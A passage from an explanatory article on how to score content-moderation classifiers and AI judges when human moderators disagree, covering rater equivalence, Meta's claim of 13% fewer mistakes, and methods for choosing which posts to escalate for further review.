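If there is no correct answer, a decision is good to the extent that people agree with it, and the average score against individuals measures that agreement. The second row is more of a compromise, since a company may believe that its policy gives a correct answer for every post and still consider it worse to miss a blatant threat than a veiled one. Other formulas could also give obvious cases more weight, but this one needs only the individual votes.

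The third row covers cases where someone can eventually find out the truth. For example, an investigator can check whether a fake login page steals passwords. In these cases, the company should score the classifier against the investigators' findings, even if it can afford to investigate only a sample of posts.

In the last row, human votes can be badly misleading. Suppose five comments all break a rule. Four contain a coded insult that only 40% of moderators recognise, and 95% recognise the violation in the fifth. One classifier correctly removes all five, while another wrongly keeps them all. Against one moderator at a time, the first scores 51% and the second 49%. Against the majority of three moderators, the first scores 48% and the second 52%. Against the majority of a very large panel, the first would score only 20%.

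Larger panels help when most moderators recognise every violation, but a team without the correct answers can't tell whether its moderators do. Resnick and colleagues prove that no panel size is always safe. They think this problem is uncommon, because people seldom believe both that a hidden correct answer exists and that all errors matter equally.

It may be more common in moderation than they suggest. Facebook's managers have said that two reviewers should in theory always make the same decision, and the accuracy score in its Phoenix audits only counted errors. A company that really holds both views would need its policy writers to rule on a sample of posts, because more reviewers' votes would not give it the correct answers.

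Majority labels also suit a situation that the two questions don't quite cover, where a forum's own procedure is to remove whatever most of its moderators would remove. The correct decision on the Marxist comment is then "remove", and the right reference is the majority view of the whole team. The forum would need many votes on close comments to learn that view.

Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that scoring against individuals also has a weakness, because it treats slips as opinions. If moderators click the wrong button 5% of the time, a classifier that is right about every obvious comment will score only 95% on those comments. The ranking of classifiers by accuracy will usually stay the same if slips are equally likely on every comment and in both directions, but it may change if tired moderators tend to approve comments.

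### What imperfect labels can hide

Even where correct answers do exist, measuring how often the labels are wrong is not enough to correct the classifier's score. Resnick and colleagues show why with a simple example in which half the items are violations and the labels are right 90% of the time for both violations and acceptable items. In a test of 100 comments, ten labels would be wrong.

A perfect classifier disagrees with the ten wrong labels and scores 90%. A second classifier that repeats all ten wrong labels and makes ten other errors also disagrees with ten labels and scores 90%, although it is right on only 80 comments. A third classifier that repeats the ten wrong labels and makes no other errors scores 100%, higher than the perfect one, although it is right on only 90 comments.

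The team can't tell these classifiers apart just by knowing that exactly 10% of the labels are wrong. It would also have to know how often the classifier makes the same mistakes as the people who labelled the test. Resnick and colleagues warn against assuming that the two sets of errors are unrelated. That assumption is especially doubtful when the same people also labelled the training data, since a classifier can learn their habitual mistakes, as Larson and Leach's document classifiers did.

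### How many raters a classifier is worth

Even a well-measured score is hard to interpret without knowing how often moderators agree with each other. Two moderators drawn from a large team with the same vote shares would agree 82% of the time on the first comment and 52% on the second, an average of 67%. B's score of 65% is therefore almost as good as a single moderator's.

Resnick and colleagues turn this comparison into a measure called rater equivalence, the smallest number of human raters whose combined judgement scores as well as the classifier. They set aside one vote on each comment as the reference, then combine some of the remaining votes into a simulated panel's prediction of that vote. They score the panel and the classifier against the same reference vote, and repeat this with many divisions of the votes and several panel sizes to find the size at which the panel matches the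 classifier. A rater equivalence of 1.96 means the classifier scores as well as a panel with two raters on 96% of comments and one on the rest.

The method for combining the panel's votes strongly affects how the classifier compares with it. If a panel of one votes "remove", a naive method predicts a 100% chance that the next person will agree. A better method bases its prediction on how often one "remove" vote was followed by another elsewhere in the data, and might predict 70%. Naive predictions make the human panel look weaker, so the classifier looks stronger by comparison. In a case study of whether Reddit votes predict which of two images people prefer, the Reddit votes did as well as a panel of 2.39 raters by the better method and 11.41 by the naive one.

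Another case study concerns personal attacks and harassment on Wikipedia. Resnick and colleagues analysed a random 2,000 of the 23,179 comments for which Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation had collected 10 to 20 ratings each. Measured by cross-entropy, an early Jigsaw classifier was equivalent to 4.24 raters. After they calibrated its outputs, so that about 70% of raters would see an attack in comments scored 0.7, it was equivalent to 7.63. Calibration had little effect on how well the classifier ranked the comments, and much of the gain came from making its confidence match how divided people were.

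The developers originally reported that the classifier did better than three raters and worse than five, using the majority of ten raters as the reference and a sample with more comments by blocked users. The newer estimate is quite uncertain, because a panel's score improves so slowly beyond the first few raters that a small change in the classifier's score changes the estimate a lot. The raters were people labelling comments for a dataset, so a classifier that matches seven of them may match fewer trained moderators.

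Rater equivalence can show that a classifier is weak even when its usual scores look respectable. One system for judging the credibility of news events had precision and recall between 50% and 75%, but Resnick and colleagues found that its rater equivalence was only 0.48, meaning it was about as informative as asking one person about roughly half of the events.

The classifier and the human moderators must be scored against the same reference. On the two comments above, a classifier that removes both agrees with individual moderators 75% of the time, eight points more than two moderators agree with each other (67%). The same classifier scores 100% against the majority, and comparing that score with the moderators' 67% would make its advantage look like 33 points.

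### Equally accurate classifiers that make different decisions

An average score also doesn't show how many decisions would change if one classifier replaced another. Two classifiers that each match 90% of the labels may make identical errors, or they may make entirely different ones and so reach opposite decisions on 20% of comments.

In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained language models to detect toxic text and varied the random seed, which sets a model's starting point in training. The versions were about equally accurate, but around 30% of English statements could be classified differently depending on the seed. In one large dataset, this was true of 38% of statements about race and 20% of misogynistic or misandrist ones. These figures cover the whole set of versions, so any two versions would probably differ less often.

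For the person who wrote the comment, this is similar to having one moderator on duty instead of another. But a site normally runs only one version, so its log has no record of what other versions would have decided.

Some of the conflicts occurred on statements that every human annotator had judged the same way. When two classifiers disagree about one of these statements, one of them is clearly wrong, whereas either decision about the Marxist comment is defensible. Scoring against individual raters gives a lower score to a version that makes more of these clear errors, but it can't help a developer choose between versions whose equally serious errors affect different users.

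The models in this experiment are now old, and many newer systems use a general language model with written instructions and no special training. The newer systems' decisions can still change when a company rewords the instructions or switches models.

### When a rater would accept either answer

All these methods assume that a rater who voted "remove" rejected "keep". But some raters may have thought either answer reasonable and picked one because they had to. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how such forced choices affect tests of language models that rate other AI systems' output. Developers usually check these models against majority labels, much as they would a moderation classifier.

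Suppose 30% of a team thinks only "remove" is defensible for a comment, 30% thinks only "keep" is, and 40% would accept either. If the undecided moderators keep comments when in doubt, 30% of the team votes to remove and the majority label is "keep". If they remove comments when in doubt, 70% votes to remove and the label is "remove". A language model whose assessment of the comment matches the team's could therefore be marked wrong because it defaults to the other label when both are defensible, while a model that assesses comments less well but shares the team's default would be marked right.

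Guerdan and colleagues prove that this can't be determined from the votes alone. They propose letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable, or adding an option such as "maybe" for cases where both answers are reasonable. In simulations, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for choosing a model as three ratings without it. A moderator handling live reports still has to choose one answer, but a team could easily add the option to a test.

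The later version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In the worst case, models selected by the usual method performed 31% worse than those selected using all the answers that raters would accept.

The earlier version includes a test on public comments rated for toxicity. The raters had not recorded whether they would also accept another answer, so Guerdan and colleagues tried several assumptions. They first assumed that nobody who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also accept "toxic". Under that assumption, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the raters' collective decision on 61% of comments, and Mistral Small on 6%. When they assumed that 40% of these raters would accept "toxic", Sonnet's match rate fell to 42% and Mistral Small's rose to 100%.

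Mistral Small probably labelled almost every comment toxic, which would explain both of its figures. The test is therefore poor evidence about which model is better, but it shows that a ranking can depend completely on something the raters were never asked.

### Meta's claim of 13% fewer mistakes

Meta (2026) announced in March that it was introducing new AI tools to enforce its rules on Facebook and Instagram, partly to reduce mistaken removals. In November, responding to employees' criticism in the *Guardian*, Meta said the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta said the figures came from its latest tests, but the *Financial Times* had reported the same numbers in June, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees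 warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

The 13% is a relative figure, so the AI systems would be wrong on 8.7% of posts if human reviewers are wrong on 10%, and on about 1.7% if reviewers are wrong on 2%. In its statement, Meta doesn't give either error rate or explain who decides what counts as a mistake.

Meta's fullest account of its testing is *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), which describes comparing the AI systems' decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers". It doesn't describe the test posts, give their number, or report how often the experienced reviewers agree with one another. One reviewer may have judged each post, or several may have voted.

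Meta has published more about a different measure, precision, the share of its removals that were correct. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label a sample of removed posts. Two may review the same post, and a third breaks any tie, so the label is the same as a majority vote of three would give. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June. These figures combine most of Meta's enforcement actions by people and software, so they can't show which makes fewer mistakes. Meta has not said that the 13% comes from the same procedure.

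The number of human reviewers a system is equivalent to depends on how divided reviewers were about the test posts. Suppose the reference label is the one a majority of experienced reviewers would choose. On posts that split them 60 to 40, replacing one reviewer with the majority vote of three would cut mistakes by 12%, so a system that made 13% fewer mistakes than one reviewer would be equivalent to slightly more than three. On posts that split them 90 to 10, a panel of three would cut mistakes by 72%, so the same system would be equivalent to little more than one reviewer.

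A count of mistakes may also hide worse performance. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 90 on posts that split 60 to 40 and 10 on posts that split 90 to 10. An AI system makes 87 mistakes, 57 on the close posts and 30 on the clear ones. The system makes 13% fewer mistakes, but its total error is 36% higher if each mistake is weighted by the margin of the vote, which is 20 points on the close posts and 80 on the clear ones.

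The reference labels can also change over time. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, the estimated share of Instagram views that were of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflow that affected how people labelled the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives largely the same explanation for a rise in bullying and harassment on Facebook. Estimates of rare violations are probably more sensitive to labelling than error rates are, but an increase of about half is far larger than 13%.

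Meta has also started using AI to help measure how common violations are. If it used AI to label the posts for testing its moderation systems as well, the tests would miss any errors that the labeling AI and the moderation systems shared. The systems are already not fully independent of the people who judge them. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that the language models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals. It also reports that Meta told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Even if the two models are equally accurate, the switch may have changed the outcome for many posts.

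Employees say the systems are not ready. They told the *Guardian* that the AI often misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removes posts that should stay up, while much smaller teams make errors harder to correct. Insiders quoted by the *Financial Times* also said performance was measured inadequately, a claim Meta rejects. These accounts come from unnamed people at a company that has been cutting jobs, and they include no error rates.

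*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) adds that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The increase could reflect more takedowns or more reports to the group, and the counts don't show how many takedowns were mistakes.

The employees and the company could both be right. If reviewers had been equally accurate on all types of posts, and mistakes then fell by 20% on nine-tenths of posts but rose by 50% on the rest, the overall fall would be 13%. Meta's examples suggest that results vary widely. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, its systems reduced mistakes by over 60%. If the 13% average comes from comparable tests, mistakes in some other areas must have fallen by less than that or increased.

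To make the claim interpretable, Meta would need a random sample of posts that both the AI and ordinary reviewers had decided using the same policy and context. Several experienced reviewers would then judge each post independently, without seeing either decision, and Meta would score both the AI and the ordinary reviewers against their votes. For posts where Meta believes the policy dictates one answer, the people who wrote the policy could rule on a smaller sample. Meta could publish the results by language, type of rule and level of agreement among the experienced reviewers without releasing any posts. Soon after the March announcement, the Oversight Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) urged the company in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* to publish its test results and show how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones.

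## Using disagreement to choose which cases get more review

A company can collect several votes on each post in a test set of a few hundred. Moderators working through a live queue usually can't do this for every post, so a team that wants second opinions has to choose which cases get them. Choosing the cases most likely to split the team is a good way to find unclear rules but a surprisingly poor way to correct mistakes.

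### Predicting a split before anyone votes

A developer can predict disagreement directly, by training a program on cases with several votes each, or indirectly, by estimating the vote share p and calculating 2p(1-p). In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) proved that the indirect method overestimates disagreement when the people judging a case have information that the program lacks.

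For example, suppose "nice try, genius" is friendly in half of the threads where it appears and an insult in the other half, and moderators who read the thread always agree. A program given only the sentence correctly estimates that moderators remove it half the time. Calculating disagreement from that estimate gives a 50% chance that two moderators disagree, whereas a program trained on observed disagreement predicts that they never do.

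Raghu and colleagues tested both methods on photographs of the retina that doctors had graded for diabetic eye disease. The direct method identified the images that doctors disagreed about with a ROC AUC of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. The indirect method scored 0.73, or 0.77 in an improved version.

Predicting disagreement about offensive language is harder. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, trained models on the text of comments to predict how widely raters' scores would vary. Across three datasets, predicted and actual variation correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.45. The models also underestimated the sharpest splits. On a scale where 1 means half the raters chose the low end and half the high end, comments near 1 received predictions of about 0.4. Noisy data explains some of this, since most comments in the largest dataset had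 only five ratings. Some of the disagreement may also come from raters' beliefs and experience, which the text doesn't reveal.

The direct method also needs several votes on each training case, but moderation logs usually contain only one, so Koshy and colleagues used an indirect method for *Venire*.

### How Venire chooses cases for a panel

Koshy and colleagues trained the language model BERT to predict how a given person would vote on a comment. They put a code for that person in front of the comment's text, and the model learned to associate each code with a way of voting. For a new comment, the model predicts everyone's vote. The software then uses these predictions to calculate the share of people who would remove the comment and the chance that two people would disagree about it.

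The researchers then simulated a moderation team using the votes of paid raters. They drew one rater's vote on each comment as the first decision and sent some comments to a panel, where a second rater voted and a third broke any tie. They counted how often the final decision matched the majority of all the raters who had judged the comment.

They compared several ways of choosing which comments to send to panels, including at random, by predicted disagreement, and by the gap between the first vote and the predicted vote share. The last method gives priority, for example, to a comment that the first rater kept but the model predicts 90% of raters would remove. It worked best on both datasets, the public toxicity ratings and the votes of raters applying r/ChangeMyView's Rule 2 against rudeness.

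| | Toxicity ratings | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Comments used for training | about 80,700 | 3,280 |
| Votes on most training comments | 5 | 1 |
| Accuracy at predicting one rater's vote | 82% | 73% |
| Accuracy at predicting the majority | 87% | 77% |
| Accuracy at predicting a split | 70% | 62% |
| Comments sent to panels to nearly match the results of reviewing all by panel | just over 30% | about 60% |

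Koshy and colleagues did not test why the Rule 2 results were worse. The training set was much smaller and had one vote per comment, and the task was also different. For a real forum, 60% is probably the more relevant figure, and it would mean a lot of extra work for a volunteer team.

The model predicted Rule 2 splits correctly 62% of the time. Human raters, who earned ten cents for each correct prediction about six of their peers, did equally well. Both were only slightly better than a program that never predicted a split, which would have been right 61% of the time because about 39% of these comments counted as split. On the toxicity ratings, where about 30% of comments counted as split, such a program would have matched the model's 70%. The model did learn something about which comments were more contentious, since its ROC AUC for splits was 0.69 on the toxicity ratings and 0.63 on Rule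 2.

### Why the most contested comments gain least

Koshy and colleagues found that choosing the comments with the highest predicted disagreement for more review did little to bring decisions closer to the majority. Their paper is inconsistent about whether this did any better than choosing at random. They note that the result contradicts what Raghu and colleagues' work on second opinions had suggested.

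The reason is that extra votes on an evenly divided comment are almost as likely to come from the minority as from the majority. If a share p of the team holds the majority view, one moderator matches it with probability p. A panel of three matches it when all three members hold that view or exactly two do, which has a probability of p³ + 3p²(1-p). Subtracting p gives the gain from using a panel:

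gain = p(1-p)(2p-1)

This is half the pairwise disagreement multiplied by the margin between the two sides. It is zero when nobody disagrees, because there are no mistakes to correct, and when the sides are equal, because there is no majority to find.

| Share holding the majority view | One moderator matches it | A panel of three matches it | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | no majority | no majority | 0 |
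| 60% | 60% | 65% | 5 |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 8 |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 10 |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 7 |

A panel's gain over one rater is largest when about 79% of the team agree. The difference in gain between 4-1 and 3-2 comments was probably even greater in the toxicity simulation, because the panel members came from the same five raters whose majority was the reference. If the members were all different people, a panel would always match the majority on a 4-1 comment, a gain of 20 points over one rater. On a 3-2 comment it would match 70% of the time, a gain of 10 points.

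Panels are far more efficient when the first vote is used to choose which comments they review. Suppose 80% of a team would remove each of 100 comments. If one moderator decides each comment, about 20 decisions will go against the majority. Panels on all 100 comments would correct about 13 of these but overturn about 3 decisions that were already right. Panels on only the 20 comments that the first moderator voted to keep would correct the same 13 without overturning any right decisions.

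This method also uncovers more disagreement. When a first vote goes against an 80% majority, the next moderator will disagree with it 80% of the time, compared with 50% on an evenly divided comment.

All of this depends on predicting the majority well, and a model that does so might make the panels unnecessary. Sending every toxicity comment to a panel of different people would have matched the majority about 91% of the time, compared with 87% for the model alone.

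The method also scrutinizes some moderators more than others. If two of a forum's ten moderators read "you people" as an insult, their removals will go to a panel, which will usually overrule them, while nobody will check the other eight when they keep such comments. Retraining the model on the panels' decisions would then reinforce the majority's reading. Sending a small random sample of decisions to panels as well would reduce this bias.

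### What moderators thought of it

Before building the tool, Koshy and colleagues interviewed eight Reddit moderators. Six said it could surface disagreements the team was missing, and three thought finding them could lead to rule changes. Most also believed disagreements were rare in their own communities, which they attributed to small teams or simple rules.

Five raised concerns about workload and three about delay. One said that if an answer takes three days, "the post is gone". Another suggested letting the first decision stand and using panels to reverse it later, like an appeal. Four thought moderators might never use the feature, partly because suspecting one's own decision takes some self-awareness.

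Five of these moderators and one other later used a working version of the tool to apply Rule 2. The tool showed how the model predicted each member of the r/ChangeMyView team would vote. It recommended a panel if the model predicted that neither side would reach 70%, and displayed a warning if the model predicted that at least 80% of the team would disagree with the decision a moderator had just entered.

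Five of the six moderators considered starting a panel when the prediction contradicted their own decision, but only two considered it when the prediction showed a divided team. Their instincts matched the simulation. Four also treated agreement from the model as a reason not to start a panel. This avoids unnecessary work, but it also means nobody checks a mistake the moderator and the model share.

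Five participants found the tool helpful in their role as newcomers to the forum. One called the model "a distilled version of past moderation decisions". Three said its predictions didn't change their view of a comment, but people can't always tell what has influenced them. Koshy and colleagues did not test the tool on a live forum.

### Using a classifier's own doubts

Where a classifier makes the first decision, its uncertainty is an easy way to choose cases for more review. Facebook's CLARA reduced the number of reviews by requesting more only when confidence was low. In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared sending moderators the comments a classifier scored as most toxic with sending those whose scores were closest to 50%. The second strategy gave better overall results at every level of review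 they tried, from 0.1% to 20% of comments.

They measured the benefit of review by estimating the accuracy of the classifier and moderators together. This equals the classifier's accuracy plus the share of comments reviewed times the share of those that the classifier would have got wrong. The formula assumes that the reviewer is always right. Suppose 100 comments each divide a team 60 to 40, and the classifier goes against the majority on half of them. The formula counts all 50 errors as corrected, but one moderator reviewing the comments would match the majority on only about 60, which is 10 more than the classifier.

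*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a study of environmental AI, shows how much this assumption can matter. In a simulation where the reviewer was right only 70% of the time, a policy designed for a perfect reviewer escalated 44% of cases. A policy that accounted for the reviewer's actual accuracy escalated 37% and cut total costs by about a fifth.

A classifier's uncertainty may also fail to identify the comments that divide people. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested a cheap commercial model, which he calls System One, on 142,658 comments from news sites. For each comment, the dataset gives the share of raters who called it toxic. The model ranked toxic comments above others fairly well (ROC AUC 0.79), but its uncertainty was slightly worse than chance (0.46) at identifying the quarter of comments that divided raters most.

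The model labeled too many comments toxic. In a random sample of ordinary comments, when the model gave a comment a 97% chance of being toxic, only 49% of raters on average agreed. So it gave very high toxicity scores to some comments that split raters about evenly.

Yadav got a better signal by asking the model about six kinds of toxicity, such as threats, insults and obscenity. He calculated the entropy of each answer, which is highest when the model gives a probability of 50%, and averaged the six. This average scored 0.75. It was high when the model was unsure about several of the six kinds, even if it was certain that the comment was toxic overall.

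The score depended heavily on which questions were asked. Three others, about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person, scored only 0.52 in the same test. The original six also scored 0.52 on 7,599 comments from a hate speech dataset. On a smaller set of 435 comments, the sub-questions raised System One's score only from 0.56 to 0.61. Perspective, a Google toxicity classifier trained on these news comments, scored 0.75 from its ordinary output and 0.68 from sub-questions on the same set. A developer should therefore check whether a classifier's uncertainty matches the votes of the site's own moderators before adding anything.

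### When escalation is worth its cost

Yadav also asked which comments a site should escalate to keep the cost of its decisions low. If p is the share of raters who call a comment toxic, the costs are:

- leaving it up: (cost of missing a toxic comment) × p
- removing it: (cost of a wrongful removal) × (1-p)
- escalating it: a fixed cost of review

In the main example, a missed toxic comment costs 5, a wrongful removal costs 1 and a review costs 0.5.

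| Share who call it toxic | Cost of leaving | Cost of removing | Cost of escalating | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.50 | Leave |
| 17% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 | Escalate |
| 30% | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Escalate |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Remove or escalate |
| 60% | 3.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Remove |

Escalating a comment has the lowest expected loss when the estimated probability that it is toxic is between 10% and 50%. The benefit is greatest at about 17%, where leaving the comment up and removing it have the same expected loss. The site should remove comments that divide raters evenly rather than escalate them, because missing a toxic comment does much more harm than a wrongful removal.

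This reversed the ranking of the two signals. Yadav averaged the cost over every possible amount of escalation. Choosing which comments to escalate by the model's uncertainty gave an average cost of 0.504. Choosing them by the spread over sub-questions gave 0.542, almost the same as choosing at random (0.546). A perfect ranking would have given 0.417.

Escalating the comments the model was least certain about worked well largely by coincidence. The model labeled too many comments toxic, so an output of 50% corresponded to about 24% of raters calling a comment toxic, not far from the 17% at which escalation helps most. When Yadav corrected the outputs to match the raters' votes and escalated those closest to 50%, the score was 0.554, slightly worse than random. He recommends using the corrected outputs to calculate the expected loss from leaving each comment up and from removing it, then escalating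 the comments for which the smaller of the two is highest. That method scored 0.505 and does not depend on the model overestimating toxicity.

The best signal also depends on how much weight each kind of mistake gets. Yadav tried 15 combinations of weights. The model's own uncertainty worked best in all 12 where a missed toxic comment counted at least three times as much as a wrongful removal, and the sub-questions worked best in the three where it counted twice as much. If both mistakes count equally, the riskiest comments are the ones that divide people evenly, so disagreement and risk give the same ranking.

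Users may not share Yadav's priorities. *How do you feel?* (Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 160 crowd workers about a fictional site's decisions on 40 tweets. Participants objected more strongly when the site acted against a harmless post than when it missed a hateful one. If one swaps the penalties for these two errors in Yadav's example, escalation is the best option between 50% and 90%, a range that includes the Marxist comment at 60%.

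The formulas have a more basic limitation. They assume that escalation, which Yadav describes as an authoritative policy decision, settles the matter. An ordinary moderator who sees only what the classifier saw can't settle it. If 30% of the team would remove a comment, a moderator drawn at random will remove it 30% of the time, with an expected loss of 0.70, and leave it 70% of the time, with an expected loss of 1.50. The average is 1.26, compared with 0.70 for removing the comment automatically, even if the review itself adds no loss. A panel vote has the same problem, because it chooses between the same two actions. On these assumptions, escalation helps only if the reviewer has more information, such as the rest of the thread, or the authority to say what the rule means.

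### Using AI agents to imitate a divided team

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, used disagreement among AI agents to try to find comments that divide people. They created five agents by giving one language model, GPT-5.4-Nano, separate instructions that emphasised preventing harm, understanding context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each agent decided whether to keep or remove a comment and wrote a justification.

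Software then measured how similar the five justifications were in meaning. The researchers sorted comments by that similarity and by whether at least four agents had made the same decision. They were most interested in comments where the agents gave similar reasons but reached different decisions. They suggest that this pattern may reflect a conflict of values, while different reasons may mean the agents understood the comment differently.

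On 1,000 comments from a hate speech dataset, the raters disagreed most where the agents were divided but gave similar reasons. On a scale from 0 to 1, average disagreement among raters was 0.81 for these 127 comments and 0.73 for the 635 on which the agents were divided and gave different reasons. Where the agents agreed, it was 0.59 if their reasons were similar and 0.34 if their reasons were different.

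The last two figures are odd. Wawer and Chudziak describe comments on which the agents made the same decision for similar reasons as candidates for automatic decisions, yet raters were more divided on these than on comments where the agents agreed for different reasons. Only 41 comments fell into this group, so the result may be due to chance. The agents were also divided on 76% of all comments, so a site couldn't escalate every comment they disagreed on.

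The table compares methods of finding the quarter of comments with the most disagreement among raters.

| Method | ROC AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of reasons combined with agreement on the decision | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Similarity of reasons alone | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| How evenly the agents' votes split | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| One agent's stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| How often one agent repeats its decision in ten runs | 0.64 | 0.49 |
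| How much the meaning of one agent's answers varies in ten runs | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| A classifier trained on raters' disagreement about 200 comments | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The combined method did better than the other untrained methods but only about as well as the trained classifier, which used the same agents' output plus human votes on 200 comments. A team that can collect that many votes may therefore gain little from the four categories. The advantage over the other untrained methods remained when the researchers used two other language models, but it disappeared when all five agents had the same instructions.

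The results don't show that the agents disagreed for the same reasons as people. One comment accused an unnamed group of destroying what "we" had built. The harm and community agents chose to remove it, and the free-expression and legal agents chose to keep it. Human raters were sharply divided too, but perhaps only because they couldn't tell who the group was. Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that their method can't distinguish missing context from a conflict of values, and that a model may invent its justification after choosing an answer.

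Both this study and Yadav's tried to predict disagreement among raters who were not working moderators. These raters may have disagreed partly because they had no detailed rule to apply.

### Correcting an error, settling a rule or limiting harm

Suppose a forum has time to escalate only one of three comments. The first is an insult that a moderator kept, though the model expects 90% of the team to remove it. The second is the Marxist comment, which would split the team 60 to 40. The third is spreading quickly and may be a threat, though only 20% of moderators would read it that way.

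If the aim is to correct errors, the team should escalate the insult. Two more moderators would both vote to remove it 81% of the time, which would reverse the decision. The same check could catch many of the crude word-filter removals that Alipour and colleagues found in Reddit's logs, since the right decision was usually fairly clear from the text of those comments.

The Marxist comment is the best choice if the aim is to settle what Rule 2 means. The whole team should review it, rather than a panel of three, because two such panels would reach opposite decisions about 46% of the time. After checking that everyone has read the same thread, the team should discuss the comment and clarify the rule. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) proposes indicators of why a language model is uncertain, including missing evidence, which could help a site tell when a case needs more context rather than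 more votes.

If the aim is to limit harm, the possible threat should be reviewed first, even though 80% of the team would keep it. With Yadav's costs, leaving it up costs 1.0, removing it costs 0.8 and escalating it costs 0.5. It should go to someone who can quickly find out whether the threat is real. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) treats the cost of a post waiting for review as proportional to the views it gets while waiting, which Yadav's fixed cost of review leaves out. The forum could hide the comment until someone has reviewed it, but if the threat turns out to be a joke, its author will have had the comment hidden unnecessarily.
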